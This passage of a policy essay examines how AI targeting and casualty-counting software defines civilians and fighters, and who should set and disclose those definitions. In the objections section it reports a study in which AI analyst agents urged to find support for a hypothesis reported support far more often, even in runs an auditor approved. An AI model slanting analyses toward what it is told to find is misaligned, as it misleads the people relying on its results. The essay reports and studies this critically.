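| Boy of 16 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unidentified man | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinic patient | – | – | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **7** | **8** |

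The membership test depends on whether the group had listed the person, and the function test uses the Red Cross's criterion of "continuous combat function". Staff applying either test presume that the unidentified man was a civilian. If he was in fact a listed gunman, the last three totals fall to 3, 6 and 7. The rule about males is the crudest, but its total looks the most certain because it is 2 whoever he was.

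The five designs would report the strike like this:

| Design | What the user sees | Best use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed definition | "4 civilians" or "7 civilians", depending on the rule | Comparing forecasts with results, or one year with another | The other totals stay out of sight |
| Most protective definition | "8 civilians" | Decisions that nobody can reverse | Some lawful attacks do not happen |
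| Several named definitions | "Membership 4, function 7, with indirect deaths 8" | Planning and public reports | Time and effort for the reader |
| Stored facts | Eleven records, which the user can sort by any rule | Counts that other people will reuse | Collecting the facts and keeping them safe |
| Referral to a person | "3 fighters, 2 civilians, 6 for review" | Rare cases with serious consequences | Skilled staff |

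### Fixed and protective definitions

With a fixed definition, an institution writes one rule and the software applies it to every case. Every Casualty's *Adopting common definitions* argues that shared definitions would help people who use casualty data and give new recorders a template. It adds that even if recorders agreed on the categories "civilian" and "combatant", they could not all apply them in the same way.

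The strength of this design is consistency. An army that forecasts and counts by one rule can tell whether its forecasts are improving. OHCHR warns that frequent changes of definition can make older data unusable. But the design can fail without anyone noticing, for example when somebody quotes "4 civilians" without the rule, or when a retrained model starts to apply the same written rule differently.

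A protective default starts from the definition that leaves the fewest people open to attack, and staff must give a reason to depart from it. In an OHCHR example from casualty recording, a team presumes that people killed in the bombing of a market were civilians unless it learns otherwise. The default makes most sense for decisions about whom to attack, because staff can add a man to a target list later but cannot undo his death. The army will spare some people whom a broader reading of the law would let it attack, and some of them may go on to kill.

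However, no single definition gives the most protection for every purpose. A system that always defaults to "civilian" helps protect a man from attack, but it could harm him if he is a captured soldier, because combatant status protects him from prosecution for fighting. The default can also distort later checks, for example if the forecast includes the clinic patient and the tally does not.

### Several named definitions

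The system can instead run each case through every definition on an approved list and label the results. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem did something similar by hand after the 2008–09 war in Gaza, when it put police officers in a separate category. According to Al-Bab's *Gaza casualty figures challenged* (2009), B'Tselem counted 1,387 Palestinians killed by Israeli forces. Of these, 773 had taken no part in the fighting, 330 had taken part and 248 were police. B'Tselem could not determine the status of the other 36.

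Readers can calculate the civilian share of the dead under either definition. If police count as fighters, the share was 56 to 58 per cent. If they count as civilians, it was 74 to 76 per cent. Each range reflects uncertainty about 36 people for whom facts are missing. The choice of definition affects 248 people, about seven times as many.

The Israeli military counted 1,166 dead. It classed 709 as combatants and 295 as not involved in the fighting, and could not classify the other 162, all males aged 16 to 50. Its figures included about 240 police officers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Report slams B'Tselem Cast Lead figures*. If the military classed all of these officers as combatants, they explain nearly two-thirds of the gap between its 709 and B'Tselem's 330. Some of the remaining gap may come from people like the paymaster. A critique on the website of SPME, an academic association,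 objected that B'Tselem's test left out recruiters, financiers and propagandists. Other differences may be factual, but B'Tselem could not compare names because the army refused to give it a copy of its list.

In multiverse analysis, a systematic version of this approach, scientists run the same data through many defensible combinations of choices, including different definitions, to see how the answer changes. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of stock-market data and had each one estimate several trends independently. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points.

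Written reviews from other AI agents then left the spread almost unchanged. It collapsed only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. If analysts labelling intelligence files can see a senior colleague's labels, their agreement may be equally weak evidence that the labels are correct.

A list of definitions can also make a result look more uncertain than it is. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper about displaying multiverse analyses, recounts a criticism of a study with 3.6 billion combinations of choices, many of them poorly justified. Gao and Xiao propose having one agent list the options and another reject invalid ones before anyone produces a result. A similar screen should drop the rule about males from the invented strike, because being male and 16 does not make someone a fighter under any legal test. The totals would then range from 4 to 8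 instead of 2 to 8.

Averaging the definitions would not help. The average of the membership and function tests is 5.5 civilian deaths, which is wrong under both.

### Storing the facts

Under this design, the database holds what staff know about each person, and the software applies a definition only when somebody asks for a total. The boy's record would give his age, what he carried, when and where he took it, what he was doing when he died, and who reported each point.

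The fields a system records limit which definitions a later user can apply. Every Casualty's *What data should casualty recorders collect?* lists the place, date and source, the number killed, each victim's name, age and sex, the type of death, and the parties involved. These facts are the easiest to collect, but on their own they would let a user apply only the crudest rule, the one about males. The membership test and the function test also require information about a person's role and conduct.

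Some fields that look factual are classifications. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets out how to record deaths for an official UN statistic, gives five values for a dead person's status: civilian, other protected person, member of armed forces, person directly participating in hostilities, and unknown. Someone who enters "directly participating" for the boy has already applied a legal test. Entering "carried two boxes to the store on Tuesday" would record what he did and leave open whether it counted as direct participation.

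Facts are often missing, too. OHCHR reported 19,519 documented deaths in 12 armed conflicts in 2022. The cause of death was unknown for 31 per cent, the victim's sex for 21 per cent and the age group for 12 per cent. Figures for non-civilians covered only two of the 12 conflicts, so the civilian share of documented deaths, 87 per cent, is not an estimate of the civilian share of all deaths in those conflicts.

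Detailed records can endanger the people in them. A database of roles, movements and contacts can also be used to choose targets, and naming a witness can get them killed. *Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (2020), a study of four organisations, found that two did no formal risk assessment. An army that keeps detailed records to count casualties should therefore restrict who can search them and for what purpose.

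### Passing the case to a person

The software can also classify the easy cases and leave the rest to staff. Lewis and Ilachinski propose something similar for protected symbols. Their program would alert an officer to a red cross on a roof but would not decide whether the building was protected, because a hospital can lose its protection and an armed group can misuse the symbol.

For this to work, the software has to recognise which cases people would dispute. Its own uncertainty is an imperfect signal, because a model can be unsure for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes that the usual checks on a model's confidence do not distinguish the model's uncertainty from human disagreement.

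Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested how well models find disputed cases. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The speakers worked from a written definition but still disagreed about roughly three in ten comments in the test set. The best models were wrong about 30 to 45 per cent of the disputed comments, compared with 9 to 23 per cent of the unanimous ones.

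None of the models reliably distinguished disputed comments from unanimous ones. Given one of each, the best model rated the disputed comment as more doubtful 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 59 per cent for a simple program based on word counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did no better than the word-count program on most of the tests. Judging comments is very different from judging intelligence files, and each dialect had only three annotators. Even so, an army should not assume that its software will refer the right cases until it has tested the software on files that lawyers have already disagreed about.

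Bazaid and Zubiaga also compared ways of training models on disagreement. The usual method keeps only the majority's label. "Soft labels" keep the split, so a comment that two of three annotators call sexist gets a value of 0.67. A third method predicts each annotator's answer separately. With soft labels, the specially trained models' predictions matched the annotators' labels more closely on disputed comments but generally less closely on unanimous ones.

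A soft label of 0.6 for the paymaster would be misleading because it looks like a probability, although every analyst may be certain of his job and of the legal test they applied. Developers would do better to predict a separate answer for each legal test. They would also need analysts to record which test they used, because disagreement can come from mistakes, and *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) cites earlier work on how hard it is to tell mistakes from genuine disagreement.

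A written list of disputed roles is a more dependable trigger for referral. Every file that mentions a policeman, paymaster or ammunition carrier would go to a human reviewer, regardless of the model's confidence. The list will miss people whose role is unknown, so they need a separate referral rule.

Referral fails when the reviewers have too little time. If they get 300 files a day and spend 20 seconds on each, they will usually accept the software's suggestion. They also need a definition to apply, or two reviewers will classify the same paymaster differently.

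### The argument for disclosure

All five designs can either show or hide the definition behind a figure. The argument for showing it has three premises:

1. Every total applies a definition.
2. Data cannot choose among the definitions.
3. An adviser who hides the choice makes it for the user.

The conclusion is that an adviser, human or software, should state the definition and say when another defensible one would change the advice.

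A total that applies no definition is hard to find. Even "ten killed" leaves out the clinic patient. Every Casualty's *Developing combat status definitions* describes one recorder that classed off-duty soldiers as civilians, and another that refused to call foreign contractors civilians because they had accepted danger for money. But different definitions often produce the same count. If a strike kills only infants, the number of civilian deaths is the same under all of them, so naming the definition tells the reader little.

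Data can rule out bad definitions. If records show that half the men in a district are farmers with no links to the armed group, counting every man as a fighter is a poor way to measure membership. But data cannot choose among the definitions that pass this kind of check. For example, it cannot settle whether a paymaster should count as a fighter, because both sides of that dispute already agree about what he does.

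An experiment supports the claim that a system that hides a choice from its users is in effect making it for them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people with some statistical training to read AI-generated analyses of questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. In one condition they saw a single, deliberately extreme result. In the other they saw three or nine results from different defensible methods. Seeing alternatives reduced the weight people gave the extreme result by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 suggested a specific alternative of their own.

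Real users won't always see the most extreme result, so the benefit may be smaller outside the experiment. The premise also fails when an army has already chosen the membership test and its commander knows this, because software that omits the test's name then takes the choice away from no one. That knowledge may not last, though, because commanders change posts and people who never saw the order receive the figures.

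The argument also assumes that the choice should belong to the user or to the institution the user answers to, though its supporters tend not to say so. This seems right for a choice about whom an army may kill. It follows only that people should know which definition their institution picked, not that each user should be free to pick one.

### Objections to showing alternatives

**Commanders need one answer.** A commander with four minutes to decide cannot study a table of legal tests. In the experiment, people who saw several results spent about two minutes and 20 seconds longer on them and reported more mental effort. Going from three results to nine seemed to help less, but the groups were too small to be sure.

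Staff don't have time to read a long menu of definitions during an attack, but they could read a short warning. The screen could show "7 expected civilian deaths; refer to higher command", and add a line only if another approved definition would change the instruction. Staff can compare the definitions in full during planning, when they have more time.

One objection is that the law requires a verdict, because a commander must either attack or hold fire and cannot treat the paymaster as half protected. This is true of attacks, and it is a good reason for an army to settle on one test in advance. The army needs that test despite the rule that doubtful cases count as civilians, because the rule deals with doubt about a person and does not clearly cover a dispute over the test itself. But a verdict can still include the test used to reach it, as court judgments do.

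Casualty counts do not need to determine anyone's legal status. OHCHR says that in armed conflict the terms in a casualty record are likely to describe facts rather than make legal determinations, and it asks recorders to explain in which sense they use them.

The most serious objection is that a menu of definitions encourages people to pick the convenient one. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test hypotheses on three datasets in about 5,000 runs. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search hard for support. The second group reported support more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. An automated auditor rejected many of the second group's runs, but the instructions still shifted the results among the runs it approved.

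People also choose analyses that match their beliefs, as one participant did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment. An official who can choose between estimates of 4 and 7 civilian deaths after a bad strike will have a strong reason to choose 4.

Hiding the menu does not prevent this, because the people who write the rule or brief the press can still choose. The Israeli officer B. said the army's definition of a Hamas operative was broader at some times than at others, and he described no menu. A better safeguard is to set the main definition before the results exist, always print the alternatives beside it, and log any change. For the same reason, Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose the instructions they gave their AI analysts. An army could keep the instructions it gave its AI with each figure, so that an inspector can see whether somebody asked for "the lowest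 defensible estimate".

### Targeting and counting

Targeting and counting seem to need different designs. Someone choosing a target must decide yes or no, often quickly, and could kill a person by mistake. This task suits one fixed test that treats people as protected when facts are missing and refers disputed roles for review. The operator should be able to see the test but not change it.

People who count the dead usually have months to do it, can correct entries, and write for readers with different purposes. Storing the facts and giving totals under several named definitions suits this work better. Recorders already use partial versions of these methods. Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* lists ranges, the majority view among sources, a ranking of sources, and discussion within the team. A majority of sources can help establish whether a man carried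 a gun, but five newspapers that call policemen "militants" may agree only because they share a definition.

When a system forecasts casualties, the commander needs one number to compare with the limit above which an attack needs higher approval, but staff should also know how the other definitions would change that number.

An army that uses different designs for targeting and for counting casualties must keep the two separate. If the casualty database copies its labels from the target list, it will record everyone the army meant to kill as a fighter, and the count will not show any mistaken identifications. Staff should instead record the facts about the dead without relying on the target list. They can then count the dead by the forecaster's rule to test the forecast, and by other rules for the public report.

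The army might attack the paymaster lawfully by its own reading and then list him as a civilian under the function test, which could be embarrassing. The two entries are compatible if the database records his status under each named test separately from whether the attack was lawful. If the army merges them to avoid embarrassment, it can no longer compare its figures with anyone else's.

### Requirements that outsiders can test

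A buyer or an inspector can check whether a system handles disagreement openly without seeing its code. Five requirements would cover most of what can go wrong:

- **A stated definition.** Each figure should come with the full rule, including how it treats unidentified people and indirect deaths. "Membership test" is too vague, because the American manual's broader indicators might make the boy a member. To test the requirement, give the rule and the case files to two outsiders and see whether they reach the system's total.
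- **A source and a date.** An inspector can pick 20 figures at random and trace each one to its evidence and to the day when someone last checked it. At Minab, such a check might have exposed the old entry for the school.
- **A range.** The function test should give 6–7 civilian deaths for the invented strike, because of the unidentified man. The system should report this separately from the gap between definitions. As *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains, a plain range across methods does not show how uncertain each result is.
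- **A version history.** The international Standards for Casualty Recording ask recorders to publish the reason for any change of definition and its exact date. All four organisations in the 2020 study had made changes, and none had publicised them as clearly as the Standards suggest. With software, an inspector can rerun last year's cases on the current version and ask for the entry that explains each difference.
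- **A sensitivity check.** The supplier should rerun the advice under every approved definition and report how often it changes. A general assurance is not enough. Gao and Xiao reran ten published studies under alternative methods and found that in five of them an explicit claim of robustness did not hold up. The work took hours and cost tens of dollars per study.

If staff had forecast the deaths in the invented strike correctly, the forecast would be 4, 7 or 8, depending on which of the three definitions that passed screening they used. The choice of definition affects who may approve the attack only if the approval limit is from 4 to 7. With a lower limit, the decision goes to a superior under all three definitions, and with a higher limit, under none of them. An army could run this check on a year of forecasts to list the attacks for which the definition affected who could approve them,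 and its lawyers could review those first.

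## Who should set the definitions

Every design in the previous section needs somebody to approve one or more definitions before the software runs. The table compares eight candidates for that role. A definition is loose if people can stretch it to fit a case after the event.

| Candidate | Legal authority | What they know | What they may gain from a loose definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| States acting together | Make and change the law of war | What their lawyers and armies tell them | A free hand in the next war |
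| Armed forces | Bind their own staff, within the law | Secret intelligence, experience of operations | More targets, fewer civilian deaths to report |
| Legislatures | Bind their own armed forces and control the money | Little, unless officials tell them | Less blame for a war they voted for |
| Courts | Interpret the law in cases before them | The evidence the parties bring | Little |
| Red Cross | None over states | Decades of legal work, contact with both sides | Little |
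| Statisticians and casualty recorders | None over targeting | How people died and what records can show | Attention or funding, if they can report larger totals |
| AI developers | None beyond their contracts | What the system learned from and where it fails | Better accuracy scores, an easier customer |
| People exposed to attack | None in the attacking state | Who does what in their own town | Safety, and for some an advantage to the side they support |

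Nobody in the table combines legal authority, good knowledge and no stake in the answer.

### States, armies, legislatures and courts

Only states can change the law of war, either by treaty or through a general practice that they come to accept as binding. A treaty definition would apply to both sides and outlast any one government. But in the 1970s states dropped the definition of a civilian for wars against armed groups, and those groups have no vote at a diplomatic conference. Changing the law through practice is also risky, because if enough armies attacked cooks and paymasters and other states accepted it, such attacks could become lawful.

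Armed forces can act much faster. The Pentagon changed its rule on doubtful cases by revising a manual, without a treaty or a vote. Officers also know which rules staff can apply under pressure. The objection is that an army that writes the definition also decides which of its own actions count as mistakes. How well a manual works also depends on the lawyers who interpret it, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has fired the military's top lawyers, according to The Intercept (2026).

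A legislature can pass a law that a defence minister cannot rewrite, and its members answer to voters. Those voters do not include the people being bombed, however, and legislators often lack the facts. The leaders of the US House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, according to the headline of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

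Judges are more independent and publish their reasons. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court refused to accept a category its government wanted. But courts have to wait for a case, and the Israeli judges said each killing had to be judged on its own facts, which doesn't much help a developer who has 5,000 files to label.

### The Red Cross, recorders and local people

The Red Cross has studied the boundary between civilians and fighters for longer than most defence ministries have, and it talks to armed groups as well as governments. But it cannot bind either, and about a dozen of its own experts withdrew their support for its 2009 guidance. Armies also suspect it of leaning towards protection, which is its job.

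Casualty recorders and statisticians know what evidence survives an attack. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that researchers often gain good judgement about values from studying facts. For example, psychologists who know how growing up in an institution affects orphans have reason to treat attachment as part of a child's well-being. Someone who has reviewed thousands of war deaths may likewise understand better than a general how little one can learn about a dead man from the word "policeman". This is a good reason to consult recorders about the definitions, but it hardly justifies letting them decide whom an army may shoot.

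Local people know whether the police take orders from the fighters and whether a young man joined a group or had no choice. Some support the group and others are afraid to contradict it, so an army can't simply take their word, but it could at least listen to them. A US statute requires the Pentagon's policy on civilian casualties to include a public way to submit allegations. Yet according to Turse, when Airwars tried to send US Southern Command its evidence of civilian casualties from the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, it found that the command had no way to handle such reports.

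### What developers decide

AI developers have no authority over the law of war, but their choices of labels, features and test answers do much to determine who counts as a fighter. A company that markets its system as accurate also has a reason to prefer the membership rule, because that rule suits the data better.

Developers also write usage policies, which limit what customers may do with a product. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted the US military to promise not to use its model Claude in weapons that can identify and fire on targets, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). NOTUS reports that the company was concerned about fully automated attacks and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon said it did not want to remove human oversight but would not let a supplier impose conditions. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract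 with OpenAI. A letter from Senator Warner's office to AI companies (2026) refers to reports that the companies had agreed in principle to an "any lawful use" standard.

Neither position settles whether the cook in the hypothetical compound may be attacked. A ban on fully automated attacks still allows software to put him on a target list for an officer to approve. Allowing "any lawful use" leaves the question to the Pentagon, under whose manual he is probably a target.

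A company may reasonably refuse work it thinks is wrong, but it is harder to defend letting it define "civilian" for a whole army, since nobody chose it for that role. Common Cause (2026), an American campaign group, wrote that adapting the law to AI surveillance is "Congress's job, not a decision to be made in a contract negotiation". The same seems true of targeting. Yet negotiators are making decisions anyway, mostly out of public view. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified systems and gave virtually no details of the contracts, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Developers can help most by demanding a written definition from the customer, checking that the labels follow it and refusing to deliver a system without one.

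### Alexandrova's three rules

"This software reduces civilian deaths" is a claim about cause and effect, but the word "civilian" depends on a view of who deserves protection. Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims. Most of her examples come from research on well-being, such as the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. She warns that researchers may impose a value that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. If the reports about Lavender are right, the team that trained it used "Hamas operative" loosely and didn't notice that this was a value judgement.

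The law settles whether a schoolchild or a uniformed soldier is a civilian, but it leaves a choice about the paymaster. Whoever makes that choice is weighing the safety of soldiers against the safety of people like the paymaster, so applying the term "civilian" can require a value judgement even though the law defines it.

Alexandrova does not want to ban mixed claims. She proposes three rules for making them:

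1. State the value assumptions behind a measure, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the result holds under all the main alternatives. If it does, the dispute makes no difference and the researchers can stop.
3. If the result changes, choose the measure in public, with the people concerned.

The second rule can overturn a finding. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes before it adopts a new program and 100 similar strikes afterwards. The earlier strikes kill 60 people whom everyone considers civilians and 40 police officers and clerks who work for the armed group. The later strikes kill 50 undisputed civilians and 70 police officers and clerks. Civilian deaths fell from 60 to 50 if the police and clerks count as fighters, but rose from 100 to 120 if they count as civilians. Alexandrova cites a similar real case, in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high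 income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on the measure.

Her example of the third rule is "What matters to you?", a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of well-being and asked the public whether they gave a complete picture.

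### Can the rules work in war?

An army can follow the first rule without giving up the secrecy it needs. The patterns its software looks for must stay secret, but the army can publish its definition of a fighter without revealing which phone records it searches. Armies fear that enemies will exploit a published definition, for example by passing gunmen off as cooks, but enemies can already do this because the Red Cross's guidance and the American manual are both public.

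The second rule needs only the army's own files, so cleared staff could apply it behind closed doors.

Consultation is much harder in war. The attacker wants a broad definition of a fighter, the armed group wants a narrow one, and the civilians in between may be unreachable or too frightened to speak, whereas British households risked nothing by answering questions about well-being. Alexandrova's procedure also promises only limited trust, since it gives a community reason to trust the values behind a measure if that community had some control over them. An army that consults its own parliament may earn the trust of its citizens, but this gives the people it bombs no new reason to believe its figures.

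Displaced families, doctors and lawyers from the region could still help decide how to count the dead, because nobody has to settle that during an attack. The Geneva Conventions also encourage the parties to a civil war to make special agreements, so enemies could in principle agree not to attack ordinary police. Where they won't talk to each other, the Red Cross is probably the best substitute.

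Good procedure is not enough for targeting, however. In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova says that the legitimacy of well-being research depends on openness, inclusion of the relevant people and attention to conflicts of values, not on getting well-being "right". A rule on whom to kill also has to be right, because a parliament could consult widely, vote fairly and still approve attacks on people the law protects. Her rules therefore suit choices that the law leaves open, and suit counting casualties better than targeting.

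### Does legal review cover decision support?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Whether decision support needs one is less clear, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The study reports the Red Cross's view that software built into a weapon platform is part of a "means" of warfare, and that software which influences how forces use weapons is a "method". States and experts have not yet examined the question systematically.

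The Red Cross's reading seems right for a program that proposes people to attack. But it could be stretched to cover even a digital map, so states would have to limit its scope. They could sensibly limit it to software that nominates targets or forecasts civilian harm. Reviewers of such software would have to ask how it defines a fighter, because they can't judge whether its use is lawful without knowing whom it lists.

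Even on a broad reading, Article 36 has gaps. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, and states that have joined need not publish their reviews. An army may also review a program before buying it, then retrain it a year later with police officers labelled as fighters. Unless the retraining triggers a new review, the army will be using a version its lawyers have not approved.

### Audits, outside counts and logs

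An independent auditor could check whether staff apply the definition an army has published, but could not find breaches of an unwritten rule. Suppose an auditor with a security clearance draws 60 files at random from a large archive. A small office could read that many. If one file in 20 breaks the written rule, the chance of finding at least one such file is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If one in 100 breaks it, the chance is only about 45 per cent.

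Outside groups record casualties that an army doesn't look for. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. American forces had used 13,629 munitions by then, and he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. According to Turse, Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, though Israeli strikes may account for some of them.

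A duty to log changes would apply whenever somebody widens a category or lowers a cut-off. Ordinary incident reporting is likely to miss these changes. If an army decides police officers are fighters and its software starts listing them, the software has not malfunctioned, so there is no incident to report.

### The American civilian harm programme

The United States came closer than most countries to building such checks into its armed forces. In August 2022 the Pentagon issued a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions for reducing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. Its own watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. A shared data platform was due to start operating in October 2025.

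In February 2025, officials in the new administration proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department had already cut off the platform's funding, stopped steering committee meetings and lost many of the staff. By the planned completion date, the end of September 2025, the department had not fully met any of the objectives. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was meant to spread expertise through the armed forces, shrank from 40 people to nine that year, and Central Command's team of ten is down to one, Turse reports. Without a common platform, the commands can each record civilian harm differently.

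The cuts did not cause all the delays. The inspector general also blames slow hiring and poor guidance, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The Pentagon has not entirely given up on the subject. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent, so a ten-hour job would take 18 minutes, but that result doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

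The legality of the cuts is disputed. One statute requires the policy on civilian casualties and another requires the centre. The inspector general found that the department "may not comply" with the policy and recommended a plan to ensure that it did, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that a plan was needed. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Crow and Warren (2026) and other Democrats made much the same charge in a July letter to Hegseth. The Pentagon had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal a requirement, which suggests it knew that the requirement was binding.

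The Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group, doubts in a Just Security article whether the inspector general's office is still politically independent. The worry is reasonable after the previous inspector's sudden dismissal, but an office that favoured the administration would have little reason to exaggerate these failures. An audit can also do little alone. The inspector found and reported the problem, but both recommendations remained unresolved.

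### Bills in Congress

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six U.S. Senate bills on military AI. Most rely on human judgement as the main safeguard. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, *S. 4656* (2026), would require that uncertain outputs go to a person for further review. It went to the Armed Services Committee in June.

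Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. It would allow an exception in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. But if the Pentagon measures both error rates using its own test of who belongs to an armed group, and that test includes paymasters, then listing every paymaster as a combatant would not count as an error for the system or the operator.

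The annual defence bill is the most likely route into law. The Senate's version kept Slotkin's ban and removed the exception. It would also require reviews of AI used in targeting, including the risk to "nontargets". Unless the final text defines "nontargets", the reviews may leave out people whose status is disputed, since a cook whom the army has labelled a fighter would count as a target. The House version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

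None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military fields an AI system, and few require anyone to monitor such harm afterwards. Neither chamber had passed its defence bill when Just Security compared them in July 2026, and the final compromise usually comes in December or January.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections against civilian harm. To learn about definitions, lawmakers would have to ask what test the software uses to classify someone as a fighter, who last changed that test and when.

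### The international talks

Decision support has no forum like the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place under a treaty on conventional weapons. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: add it to those talks, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political will.

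The UN General Assembly arranged informal, non-binding exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for these exchanges, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules on data, human control and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

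A moratorium would stop armies from applying a bad definition to thousands of people at once, but it would not improve the definition, because human analysts would go back to sorting people by the same unwritten rule. To improve it, states would have to use the pause to write the rule down.

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons. During a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tried out ASGARD, a prototype meant to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. British officials also failed to record it in Iraq. Without a count, the army cannot tell whether its faster decisions are worse.

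### Why governments resist binding rules

The main reason is competition. According to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting as one of the uses of AI. This is a serious argument against adding reviews during an attack. Maven helped direct munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to a Pentagon official's sworn statement quoted by Just Security. One reviewer working eight hours a day would have had less than a minute for each target. But deciding in advance whether a paymaster is a fighter takes no time during battle and may save some. Human Rights Watch adds that an army should not use time pressure it created itself as an excuse to skip precautions.

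In Air & Space Forces Magazine, David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who criticised zero limits on civilian deaths, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent like China, because the war would be far faster and larger. According to the Pentagon's 2022 plan, its methods would work in both kinds of war. Deptula may be right about the procedures, but most enemy forces in a war with such an opponent would wear uniforms, so a binding definition of a fighter would rarely hinder targeting. Military officials also told the inspector general that cutting the programme increased the risk to their own personnel and missions.

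Governments also worry that armed groups will exploit any rule that protects people in doubtful cases. Some groups will, but some already exploit the existing ban on attacking civilians, and states accept that ban anyway.

### One authority or two

One compromise is to let the law determine who may be attacked, using a government's published interpretation where the law is unsettled, and to let independent bodies decide how to count the dead.

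There is a case for leaving both with the armed forces. They have intelligence that outsiders will never see, including the names of secret members of an armed group. A single definition also lets them compare forecasts with results. An outside body may have its own loyalties, or may have to rely on officials whom the armed group controls.

The main argument for splitting is the conflict of interest, since an army that copies its target labels into its casualty records hides its own mistakes. Suppose an army reports 900 fighters and 100 civilians among 1,000 dead, while an independent body counts 300 civilians. The body's records show that 150 of the extra 200 were police officers and clerks, whom the two sides classify differently, and 50 were farmers whom the army mistook for gunmen. The army needs better intelligence to avoid more mistakes like those about the farmers, but how to classify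 the police officers and clerks is a matter for lawyers and parliament, because better intelligence would not have changed the army's view of them. With only its own count, the army would have no reason to look into either group.

Splitting the task between the army and an independent body seems better, provided that the army keeps testing its forecasts by its own rule and the independent body publishes totals under several definitions, including the army's. The body could be a national statistics office that reports to parliament, with help from the UN human rights office and groups such as Airwars. It would have no say over targets, but it would need access to some secret files and would have to keep a few of its findings secret.

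The legal half of the split is weaker because the law does not settle the status of the paymaster or the cook. A legislature has the best claim to decide it, after hearing from officers, the Red Cross and people who know the region. If the legislature won't, the defence ministry should at least publish the choice it has made.

Independent counting also depends on the military's cooperation. Recorders need the time and place of each strike, and it helps to know whom the military thinks it killed. US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates for Somalia in 2025 and did not need anyone's permission. A statute would have to require the release of these facts and punish noncompliance with a penalty or a loss of funds, because the Pentagon has already let much of a programme required by law run down.
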